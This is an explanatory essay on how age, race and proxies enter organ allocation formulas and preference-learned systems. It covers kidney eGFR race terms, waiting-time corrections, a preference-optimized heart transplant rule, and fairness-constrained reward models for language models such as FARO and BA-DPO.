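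It is harder to show that the program needs to consider longevity. The statute requires equitable allocation, and Eidelson notes that this leaves open whether longer-lived patients should come first. HHS's regulations on the best use of organs are a better basis for the argument. But HHS rejected a similar argument when it issued the age regulations in 1979. It considered a hypothetical medical school that turned away applicants of 35 and over because they would practice for fewer years. HHS accepted that age might be a reasonable measure of years in practice, but it still ruled the policy out, reasoning that the school's basic aim was to train competent doctors and that broad appeals to efficiency could not justify excluding people by age.

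Eidelson thinks the distinction between the two kidney plans may be one of form rather than substance. Both used age to estimate how long a patient would live. Under the survival score, too, some patients miss out on a better kidney because they are a year too old, though nobody could show that they differ clinically from those who just qualify. The score predicts survival better than age alone, mostly because of its other inputs, but what matters under the Act is what age itself adds.

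He also offers a more charitable reading, based on what a rule expresses. In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency ran two analyses that valued saving a person over 70 at about two-fifths less than saving a younger adult. Older people came to an agency meeting wearing price tags that advertised seniors at 37% off. They objected to the suggestion that they were worth less, regardless of the statistics on life expectancy. Placing age among medical facts such as diabetes may soften that message, but the Act has no test for what a rule expresses.

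Another weakness of the proxy argument is that it relies partly on the OPTN's lack of heart data. If the OPTN collected those data and added them to the formula, age would add less to its predictions, and a large weight on age would be harder to justify.

### The race term in kidney function

Race also entered the waiting list as a predictor. Doctors usually use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A low estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, indicates poor kidney function. Older equations added a term for black patients because black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine than other participants at the same measured filtration rate. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the term made a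 black patient's kidneys look healthier than those of a non-black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. It raised the estimate by about 16 to 18%, according to Consultant Live's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*.

An adult on the list who isn't on dialysis starts to build up waiting time only when the eGFR is 20 or lower. Suppose a black woman's eGFR is 20 without the race term. The race term raises it by 16% to 23.2, so she doesn't qualify until the figure without it falls to 20 / 1.16 ≈ 17.2. If she loses 2 points a year, that takes about 1.4 years. She would also start to build up waiting time if she went on dialysis, which limits the delay but means she has to get sicker first.

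The OPTN's board banned formulas with a race term on June 27, 2022, effective July 27. Hospitals may use any formula without one. One legal reason for treating race and age differently here appears in the conference report on the Age Discrimination Act, which described age as often a reasonable distinction and race as a necessarily arbitrary one. Consistent with this distinction, Title VI has no exception for useful proxies.

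The ban changed little in its first year. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared that year with the one before. The share of black patients joining the list who qualified through dialysis fell from 61% to 55%, as one would expect if more of them qualified earlier on a blood test. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.5% to 29.5%. Howell cautions that these shifts may be part of a longer trend.

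### Correcting the waiting times

The ban applied only to new calculations. Black patients already on the list kept the late start dates that the old formula had given them, and those dates still affected their rank. Deleting the race term did not correct waiting time, a permitted feature that had become a proxy for race.

On December 5, 2022, the OPTN board voted unanimously to correct the waiting-time dates (*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022)). Hospitals had a year from January 5, 2023, to tell every kidney patient on their lists about the policy, search old records for evidence that a black patient would have qualified earlier without the race term, and apply to have that patient's waiting time backdated.

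Hospitals were slow to finish. Six months in, the OPTN had processed 6,103 corrections, but only 12 of 232 kidney programs had certified that they were done. Howell (2024) found in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* that the total had reached 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients by January 3, 2024. By the next day, all 230 active programs had certified. The median correction was 1.7 years, a quarter were 2.9 years or more, and the largest was 21 years. By then, 2,709 of these patients had received a kidney from a deceased donor.

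Hospitals continued correcting dates for patients who joined the list later, and by June 2025 they had corrected the dates of 21,119 patients, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), a report on a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine. The study linked the policy to higher transplant rates among black patients. OPTN (2024) found that a black patient's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points in the two years after the ban on race terms.

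Moving one patient up a ranking moves someone else down. Consultant Live reports that transplants for other groups didn't fall. A growing supply of kidneys helps explain why. In the year after the ban, surgeons performed 26,835 kidney transplants, up from 24,435. White patients received nearly 700 more, although their share of the total fell slightly. Even so, a patient overtaken by someone with a corrected date may have waited longer than he otherwise would have.

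The repair also relies on the feature that the ban removed. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, explains that race is the first criterion for a correction. If the list records a patient as white, the hospital doesn't check the other criteria. Hospitals therefore need accurate records of race, and a June 2025 policy notice from the OPTN requires them to document how they carry out the policy. Fit-then-fix also needs such records, but here the record determines whether a particular patient gets a correction.

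The repair covers only patients who are on the list, so it came too late for those who had already died waiting. It also depends on old laboratory results. In January 2024 the OPTN had 781 applications it had been unable to process, some because they lacked dates or lab values and others because the patient didn't qualify.

### Race in the rating of donors

The second formula, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, rated kidneys instead of patients. It used ten facts about the donor, including whether the donor was African American, to estimate the risk that the kidney would fail. Analysts had fitted it to the outcomes of nearly 70,000 transplants from 1995 to 2005.

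In the version of the formula that the OPTN published in 2012, race had a weight of 0.179, more than diabetes (0.130) or high blood pressure (0.126). Since e^0.179 ≈ 1.20, the formula assigned a black donor's kidney a 20% higher risk of failure than an otherwise identical kidney from a non-black donor. A black donor of 40 got about the same rating as a non-black donor of 52. This difference could move a kidney out of the best fifth, which goes first to patients with the longest expected survival, or into the group that surgeons most often turn down.

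The OPTN refitted the index in 2024 without race or hepatitis C status. But if high blood pressure is more common among black donors, the new weight on high blood pressure will include part of the old weight on race. Fit-then-fix would have avoided this but reduced accuracy somewhat further.

### One score from many criteria

The kidney system sorts patients into categories and then ranks them by points within each one, so a patient just outside a category can lose to everyone in it. The OPTN's intended replacement, continuous distribution, does away with the categories. Every patient gets a single total:

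score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

Each r is a rating from 0 to 1 on one criterion, such as waiting time or how hard the patient is to match, and each w is that criterion's weight. Lungs are already allocated this way. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports that transplant rates rose in early studies of the lung score.

Somebody has to choose the weights, and the OPTN sought the public's views through the analytic hierarchy process. In this kind of survey, people compare criteria in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a respondent rates waiting time 2 times as important as expected survival and 4 times as important as being hard to match, and rates expected survival 3 times as important as being hard to match. An analyst can multiply each criterion's three ratios,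 counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and take the cube root:

- waiting time: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- expected survival: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.14
- hard to match: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.44

Dividing each result by their sum gives weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 3 would make waiting time 6 times as important as being hard to match, but the respondent said 4. The method measures this inconsistency with a ratio that should stay below about 0.1, and here it is 0.016.

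The weights in the kidney exchange survey were inferred from choices between patients. In the analytic hierarchy process, respondents state the weights more or less directly and never see a patient, so they can't guess a patient's race from a description. But they may not know what they are weighing. "Waiting time is twice as important as survival" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how much waiting and how much survival. The committees do this when they write the rating scales. If 10 years of waiting earns the full rating, a weight of 0.56 makes each year worth 0.056 points. If 5 years earns it, each year is worth twice as much, even though the respondents' answers are the same.

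The committees also choose the criteria. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* covers their decisions on the criteria and the rating scales. Their proposals must satisfy the transplant statute, HHS's regulations and the civil rights laws, so respondents can't give weight to race. This is constraint-based exclusion, as in the kidney exchange survey, although in that survey a sample of the public picked the features. Age is harder to keep out. If the survival score supplies the rating for expected survival, everyone who gives weight to survival also gives weight to age, perhaps without realizing it. That weight could affect the allocation of every kidney for which the criterion counts, whereas today it affects only the best fifth.

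None of this has reached kidney patients yet. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the committee's chair told members the project "has been shelved for now" and acknowledged their frustration after years of work. In November the OPTN still listed the project as paused. As of late 2026, kidneys still appear to be allocated under the system of categories and points, with the survival score deciding priority for the best fifth of them.

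### The federal rule on clinical algorithms

The OPTN removed race from its formulas by changing its own policies, but a newer federal rule addresses such formulas throughout health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024, HHS published a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI systems and simple formulas like the one for eGFR.

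The rule, at § 92.210, bars health care providers from discriminating through such tools (McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). Providers also have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, age or another protected feature, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A hospital would have to examine an eGFR formula with a race term, but the duty to search doesn't extend to a tool that uses only proxies, such as postcodes or waiting times that started late because of an older formula.

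A federal court has since struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The June 2026 Federal Register notice does not list § 92.210 among the vacated sections, and HHS (2026) announced on June 1 that the core protections remain in effect.

The rule's requirements on race are less certain than they were, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and HHS's Title VI regulations no longer cover disparate impact. A hospital that uses a tool with race as an input still has to justify it. If a tool leaves race out and still disadvantages black patients, it is now less clear that HHS would act without evidence of intent to discriminate. Section 1557 takes its ban on age discrimination from the Age Discrimination Act, so the exception that allowed the survival score probably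 applies here too.

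## Heart transplants: asking people about outcomes rather than patients

The surveys described so far asked people to compare patients, crash victims or criteria for ranking patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare whole transplant systems. Participants saw two sets of yearly results for American heart transplants, including how many patients would die waiting, and chose the set they preferred. A computer then searched for an allocation rule that would score well by those preferences. Participants did not judge individual patients, so they could not rate one lower for being black or for drinking.

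Zilberstein and colleagues base their argument for this design on the difference between means and ends, not on prejudice. Someone who gives a heart to the younger of two patients may want it to add as many years of life as possible, and be guessing that the younger patient will gain more. The researchers think people should state the goals, and that optimization should be used to choose the patients.

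### Six measures

| Measure | Range | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year after listing | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year of listing | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from distressed communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
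| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Life years gained are a recipient's predicted survival with the heart minus the predicted survival without it. A community is distressed if it scores at least 80 out of 100 on the Distressed Communities Index. Patients count as hard to match if they have blood type O or are sensitized against more than half of donors.

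In one sample question, option B gains 10.4 life years per heart, compared with 9.7 for option A. B also raises waiting-list survival from 53.5% to 67.4%, with 692 fewer deaths a year. But it cuts the transplant rate for distressed communities from 62.6% to 57.2%, which means 55 fewer transplants. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The model scores each option by converting every measure to a fraction of its range, multiplying it by its weight, and adding the results. With the average weights, B scores about 0.08 higher overall. It is ahead by 0.015 on life years and 0.077 on waiting-list survival, and behind by 0.009 on the other four measures combined.

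Unlike people who weigh criteria in the analytic hierarchy process, these participants knew how much of one outcome they were trading for how much of another, so their weights imply exchange rates. One more life year per heart adds 0.37 / 17 ≈ 0.022 to a system's score, and one more percentage point on the rate for distressed communities adds 0.09 / 60 = 0.0015. A system could therefore lower that rate by about 14.5 points, gain one life year per heart, and keep the same score.

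### How the questions find the weights

The procedure assumes that each person has six weights, none below zero, that add up to 1. It narrows them down as follows:

1. Take the center of all the sets of weights that are still possible. At the start, this gives every measure the same weight.
2. Construct two options that are equally good under those central weights, and ask the person to choose.
3. Discard the sets of weights that conflict with the answer, allowing a small margin for error. Find the new center and ask again, up to 30 times.
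4. If the remaining sets still differ too much, spread millions of candidates across the possibilities. Have the person rank a small random sample of them through further paired questions, discard every candidate that the ranking rules out, and repeat until one is left.

The first three steps are fast but can stall. The fourth is slower, but it is certain to reach the target accuracy if the person answers consistently, and Zilberstein and colleagues proved a limit on the expected number of questions.

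They also proved that without an assumption like the weighted sum, finding the best compromise between just two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of measures. But a weighted sum cannot represent a strict minimum, such as a requirement that the rate for distressed communities never fall below 50%.

### The participants

Twenty-six people finished the survey, after 40 questions on average. Another 22 gave up, after about eight on average. Those who finished then answered ten more random questions, and their fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80% with the "too close to call" answers left out. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a wrong prediction is not counted as an error when the model put the two options within 0.1 of each other.

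To check whether the weighted sum was too simple, the researchers took the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing and gave three language models their explanations and earlier answers. The language models' best accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum, a difference of four questions in 130.

The sample is a weak basis for a national policy. The researchers recruited 26 participants through academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and the published racial breakdown has no category for black participants. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centers in the United States, but that has no bearing on whether these participants judge as patients or surgeons would.

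Even if the sample were random, the average weight on hard-to-match patients would be uncertain by about ±0.06, more than half its size. The standard deviation for that measure exceeds the average, so a few participants probably cared about it a great deal while most cared little, and the average understates how much those few cared.

### The optimized rule

The existing American rule sorts patients into tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks them by waiting time within each tier. It doesn't factor in how long each patient would live with the heart.

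The optimized rule gives each patient a score made up of the predicted life years gained and a correction for the other goals. To learn the correction, the researchers first computed the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, knowing in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a small neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, explains why a correction helps even when life years are the only goal. A type AB patient can take a heart of any blood type, so giving that patient a type O heart today may leave a type O patient without one.

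Zilberstein and colleagues then simulated April to December 2019 with real records of donors and patients:

| Measure | Existing rule | Most life years first | Optimized rule | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
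| Rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best score | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives the existing rule 54%, but the scores in its own results table work out to 66%.

The 66% and 95% figures both depend on where their scales start. Waiting-list survival adds about 0.21 to every rule's score, nearly half of the best total, but hardly differs between rules. Measuring progress from the existing rule is more informative. Measured that way, the optimized rule closes 84% of the gap to perfect hindsight, and choosing the patient who gains the most life years closes 77%.

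Life years account for about 91% of the optimized rule's improvement over the existing one. The optimized rule and the rule that puts life years first, the two that don't rely on hindsight, differ by only 0.011, far less than the 0.1 margin at which the fitted weights became reliable for individuals. The researchers do not report asking participants to choose between the actual results of these rules.

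### What respondents cannot express

The heart transplant survey is a strict form of constraint-based exclusion because it gives respondents no way to express a view on patients' race or drinking. The kidney exchange survey also left out race, but it let respondents judge patients' drinking.

The ban on negative weights also excludes some values. A participant who resented poor communities could keep choosing options that gave them fewer transplants, but the lowest weight the model can assign to those transplants is zero. The participant can therefore withdraw support from a group but cannot make harming it a goal. This achieves part of what Harsanyi wanted when he excluded malicious preferences.

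The same design excludes principles that many people sincerely hold, such as the view that a patient's past behavior should matter or that a car should disregard a victim's sex. These principles concern how to choose, so a survey about outcomes can't record them. A participant who thinks a hospital should never consider age can't say so, and may vote for more life years without realizing that considering age could help to produce them.

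### Age and race in the life-years estimate

Suppose a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old would each live one more year without a transplant, and the models predict that with a new heart the younger patient would live 16 years and the older 9. The younger gains 15 years and the older gains 8. Unless the correction outweighs that difference, the 35-year-old gets the heart, although no participant expressed a preference for younger patients.

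Younger patients don't always gain more from a transplant, because the estimate subtracts the years a patient would live without one. A 65-year-old close to death gains more than a 35-year-old who could live another decade without one. The overall effect on older patients therefore has to be measured, but Zilberstein and colleagues report no results by age or race, even though transplant records include both.

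The paper also doesn't name the data the rule uses. It reports only that the neural network has 11 inputs and that the survival models behind the life-years estimate use 120 facts about the patient and donor to predict survival after a transplant, and 30 about the patient to predict survival without one. At least one of the network's inputs probably carries information about where patients live, since the rate for distressed communities was 5.4 points higher under the optimized rule than under the rule that considers only life years.

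The estimate is also imprecise. In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) describe survival models with the same numbers of inputs and training cases. Their model of survival after a transplant puts two recipients in the right order 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the kidney survival score. They call its accuracy on par with the best available models. A rule that ranks patients by such estimates will often give the heart to one patient over another because of a small, unreliable difference.

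Race can enter through the same models. If black patients have died sooner after transplants because they received worse follow-up care, a model trained on those records will predict fewer years for them, which will lower their priority. Leaving race out of the 120 inputs wouldn't prevent this if the inputs include proxies such as insurance or address. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Matching via Coarsening with Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that historical inequities in the registry can affect the predictions and that using these predictions risks worsening inequity. Anagnostides and colleagues think maximizing life years is likely to conflict sometimes with fairness between ethnic groups.

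Applying fit-then-fix to race in the survival models could remove some of this without changing the participants' weights. Age is harder to remove, because an estimate of life years that ignores age is not a good one. The optimized heart rule would also apply its estimate to every heart, whereas the kidney rule does so only for the best fifth of kidneys. The heart rule would therefore rely far more on the legal argument that age is an acceptable proxy for medical facts.

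### Equity as one goal among six

The Distressed Communities Index rates places, usually ZIP codes, on figures such as poverty, joblessness and vacant housing. It doesn't use race, but black Americans are more likely than white Americans to live in the places it rates as distressed. A rule that favors those places may therefore narrow a racial gap without using anyone's race.

The measure uses ZIP code as a proxy for disadvantage, so it misclassifies some people. It counts a surgeon who lives in a distressed ZIP code as disadvantaged, but not a poor patient in a prosperous suburb. It also averages over everyone from distressed ZIP codes, so an allocation rule could raise it by choosing younger or healthier residents while older and sicker ones did no better than before.

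Including equity in the survey also lets participants trade it away against other goals. The protection for distressed communities depends on the weight of 0.09 that 26 people gave it. A designer who considers equal access a requirement could set a minimum rate outside the survey and let participants weigh the remaining goals. The researchers' method could probably allow this, since *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* suggests adding constraints to the hindsight calculation so that the rule learns from a fairer example.

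Both equity measures count only patients on the waiting list. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) identify gatekeeping of admission to the list as a source of inequity. In *Top Things to Know*, a summary for the American Heart Association, St. Laurent (2026) names socioeconomic status, insurance and location as major influences on access to donor hearts. If hospitals turned away more poor patients before listing them, the transplant rate for distressed communities could stay the same or rise, because the figures would not include those patients.

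## Reward models trained under group fairness constraints

A reward model has no labeled column for race that engineers could delete, but they can impose a fairness requirement while they train it. Similarly, a hospital that requires equal access can set a minimum transplant rate for poor communities before it optimizes anything else. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, FARO, that fits a reward model to people's preferences but limits how much the model's average results may differ between groups, such as men and women.

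### Putting a price on unequal results

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response people preferred (y_w), the response they rejected (y_l) and a group S. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into the probability that the model sides with people's choice:

p = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Ordinary training minimizes the preference loss:

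L = −E[log p]

An example adds 0.11 to the loss if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. FARO adds a term for every fairness constraint c:

min over r, max over λ ≥ 0: L + Σ λ_c × (gap_c − tolerance_c)

This is a Lagrangian, a standard way of handling constraints by charging for violations. Each λ is the price of letting one gap between groups exceed its tolerance. Training alternates between two steps:

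1. Hold the prices fixed and fit the reward model until the total stops improving.
2. Raise the price on each violated constraint in proportion to the excess. Lower it where there is room to spare, but never below zero.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.02, the gap is 0.10 and the step size is 5. The penalty weight rises by 5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.40. If the next model has a gap of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.05. If no gap ever exceeds its tolerance, every weight stays at zero and FARO is the same as ordinary training.

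Comparing every pair of nine groups would take 36 comparisons, so Choi and colleagues compare only a reference group with each of the other eight. Two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference can then differ from each other by up to 0.04.

### The three constraints

An engineer picks one of three constraints. S is a sensitive attribute, meaning an excluded feature, and U is an unrestricted attribute that may affect results.

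- Demographic parity requires the average p to be about the same in every group: |E[p | S=i] − E[p | S=j]| ≤ γ.
- Equalized odds requires the same thing separately for two kinds of example, Y=1 and Y=0: |E[p | S=i, Y=y] − E[p | S=j, Y=y]| ≤ κ.
- What the paper calls counterfactual fairness requires it at each level k of U: |E[p | S=i, U=k] − E[p | S=j, U=k]| ≤ μ.

In the usual definition of equalized odds, Y is the true outcome, as in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020). Choi and colleagues instead set Y to 1 when the model ranks the preferred response higher. Their version therefore compares the model's confidence across groups separately for examples where it agrees with people and examples where it disagrees, but doesn't limit how often it disagrees. Suppose p is always 0.8 when the model agrees and 0.3 when it doesn't. The model could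 agree with people on 90% of one group's examples and 60% of another's and still satisfy the constraint exactly.

An earlier draft, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues' *Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization*, defines Y as the human preference. That doesn't work either, because every example lists the preferred response first, so Y is always 1 and equalized odds becomes demographic parity.

### Results on employment records

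Choi and colleagues first tested the method on ACSEmployment, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict whether people have jobs. They compared three FARO models with an unconstrained one and with one whose decision thresholds they adjusted after training:

| Measure | Unconstrained | Adjusted afterwards | FARO, parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, "counterfactual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
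| Accuracy | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Parity gap | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Gap within levels of U | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.042 |

The parity constraint cut the parity gap from 0.037 ± 0.026 to 0.007 without any visible loss of accuracy, though the starting gap was small and uncertain. Each constraint mainly improved its own measure. Training for parity did not change the equalized-odds gap, and training for equalized odds slightly widened the gap within levels of U.

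### Results on language models

For language models, Choi and colleagues trained the reward model on PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The participants rated the models' responses, and the dataset records each participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other details.

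Choi and colleagues then used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, two people enter a lawyer's office, one carrying papers and the other in a wheelchair, and the question is who failed to understand the discussion. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The reward model scored the options and the researchers took the highest. On such ambiguous questions, the bias scores (where zero means no lean toward or against stereotypes) were:

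| Model | Original | Parity | Equalized odds | "Counterfactual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy on these questions changed by at most 1.3 points for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 1.9 to 4.4 points for Phi.

In a second test, the reward model picked the best of ten responses to prompts that mention people's identities, and a separate model rated the responses' toxicity. The score is the toxicity of the picked responses divided by that of responses taken directly from the language model. On Gemma, this ratio fell from 0.71 for the baseline to 0.19 with the equalized-odds constraint. On the other two models, the best constraint lowered it by less than 0.1.

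It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the constraints, because the BBQ baseline is the original language model, which was not trained on PRISM. Learning from people's ratings may reduce stereotyped answers by itself, so a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint would be a better baseline.

The groups are also a poor match for the test. PRISM's demographic details describe the people who wrote the prompts and rated the responses, so the constraint makes the reward model agree about equally with male and female raters, for example. But BBQ measures how a model treats the people described in the question. A model could agree equally well with all groups of raters and still assume that the man in the wheelchair was confused.

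### What the guarantee covers

Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gaps exceed their tolerances by no more than

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ) / n_min))

The first term is the error remaining after fitting the model in each round. The second shrinks as the number of rounds T grows (R is a cap on the penalty weights for the fairness constraints). More computation reduces both. The third depends on n_min, the number of examples from the smallest group, and only more data from that group will reduce it. With 100 examples, it is ten times as large as with 10,000.

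Groups quickly become small when an engineer combines attributes. Three genders, six age bands and six ethnic groups make 108 combinations, so PRISM's 1,500 participants would average 14 to a group. Each participant made many ratings, but one person's ratings tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. The third constraint divides the data further because it requires enough examples from every group at every level of U.

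The proof also has two weaknesses. It assumes that the constraints are convex in the model's parameters, which lets the researchers average the parameters from all the rounds. The constraints aren't convex for neural networks, and averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a bad one. The proof also assumes that a gap in average p is never smaller than the gap in actual rankings. This is false if, for example, p is 0.51 on every example from one group and 0.49 on every example from another. The gap in p is then 0.02, but the model ranks the preferred response higher every time for the first group and never for the second. Engineers who use FARO on language models should therefore measure the gaps on new data rather than rely on the formula.

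### When every annotator shares the prejudice

All three constraints concern agreement with people's choices. Whether the choices were prejudiced doesn't enter into them.

Suppose annotators read about patients who are medically alike, half of whom belong to group R. For each patient, they compare a response recommending a transplant with one advising against it. 90% of annotators prefer the recommendation when the patient is outside R, but 90% prefer the advice against it when the patient is in R.

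An ordinary reward model learns to favor the recommendation with probability 0.9 for the other patients and 0.1 for members of R. Its average agreement with the annotators is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for both groups. The parity gap is therefore zero, so the penalty stays at zero and the model keeps all of the prejudice. The model also satisfies equalized odds, because it is equally confident about both groups. It satisfies the third constraint too, provided the prejudice is equally strong at every level of U.

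The constraint does act when annotators are more divided about one group than the other, but it doesn't necessarily help. The table shows the probability with which a model favors the recommendation. It assumes equal numbers of comparisons for each group and a model that can fit the groups separately:

| Annotators preferring the recommendation (others / R) | Ordinary training (others / R) | Exact parity (others / R) |
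|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 90% / 60% | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.68 |
| 90% / 40% | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.32 |

In the second row, average agreement starts at 0.82 for the other patients and 0.52 for R. No model can raise agreement for R above 0.60, because the annotators disagree with one another. The model therefore reaches parity mostly by becoming less sure about the other patients, and it ends up favoring R. In the third row, the annotators are just as divided but lean toward refusal, and so does the constrained model. The constraint responds to how evenly the annotators split, whichever answer they prefer.

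Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that a more general version of this problem exists. If every annotator's bias toward an attribute rises by some fixed amount and the attribute's true value falls by the same amount, the predicted votes don't change. Votes alone therefore aren't enough to distinguish a prejudice that all annotators share from a real difference in quality.

They also ran an experiment in which each response was signed with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who on average favored names coded as women's and as black people's, though a third leaned the other way on race. At first, the language models used each kind of name about half the time. After direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, the models used the favored names 96 to 99% of the time. A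 method that gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model fits worst undid only 4 to 18% of the shift.

Ferrara and colleagues' own method undid 81 to 95%. It adds a separate bias term for the attribute during training and drops that term from the finished model, much as fit-then-fix does with race. The method works only if someone names the attribute and it can be read from the response. Someone also has to choose how often the finished model should show the attribute, because the votes can't be used to work out how much of the preference was bias. By default, the model shows it as often as it did before training, which preserves any bias it already had.

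### Constraining the answer instead

Fairness constraints can correct for biased labels in some settings. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers data in which qualified members of a disadvantaged group are missing or wrongly labeled as unqualified. It studies a rule called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. Under certain conditions on the amount of bias, the correct classifier is the one that obeys this rule and is most accurate on the biased data. If the bias is too strong, the rule can produce a classifier that rejects everyone. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and classifiers, as long as the most accurate classifier is itself fair.

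This works because the prejudiced classifier violates the rule and the correct one satisfies it. But in the first row of the transplant table, the prejudiced reward model satisfies FARO's rule. An engineer could get closer to the 2019 result by requiring the model to favor the recommendation equally often for both groups. The prejudiced model fails this requirement by 0.80. The requirement is demographic parity as Xu and colleagues define it, where the decision itself must be independent of the group. To apply it, somebody must label which response is favorable to the patient, and many prompts have no such response.

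Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, apply parity to reward scores. They gave eight reward models 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight disciplines, treating the disciplines as social groups and assuming that the abstracts were equally good. All eight models gave significantly different average scores to different disciplines. But each abstract was paired with a different prompt, and reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so some of these differences may be arbitrary. They would also be harmless in ideal training on these scores, where only differences between responses to the same prompt matter.

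Another approach is to ask the people whom the prejudice would hurt. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) collects comparisons separately from a target population and a protected group. It then maximizes the first group's reward while guaranteeing the second group a minimum reward. If members of R don't share the prejudice against them, their answers provide the unprejudiced judgments missing from the other annotators' votes. An engineer still has to decide how high to set the minimum.

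### Whether a fairer reward yields a fairer trained model

Choi and colleagues also claim that fairness carries over from the reward model to the language model trained with it. By their theorem, the gap between groups for a language model trained with the FARO reward exceeds the gap for one trained with an ordinary reward by at most a small error. They argue that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in behavior. They stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions" in the earlier draft but omitted that condition from the 2026 version.

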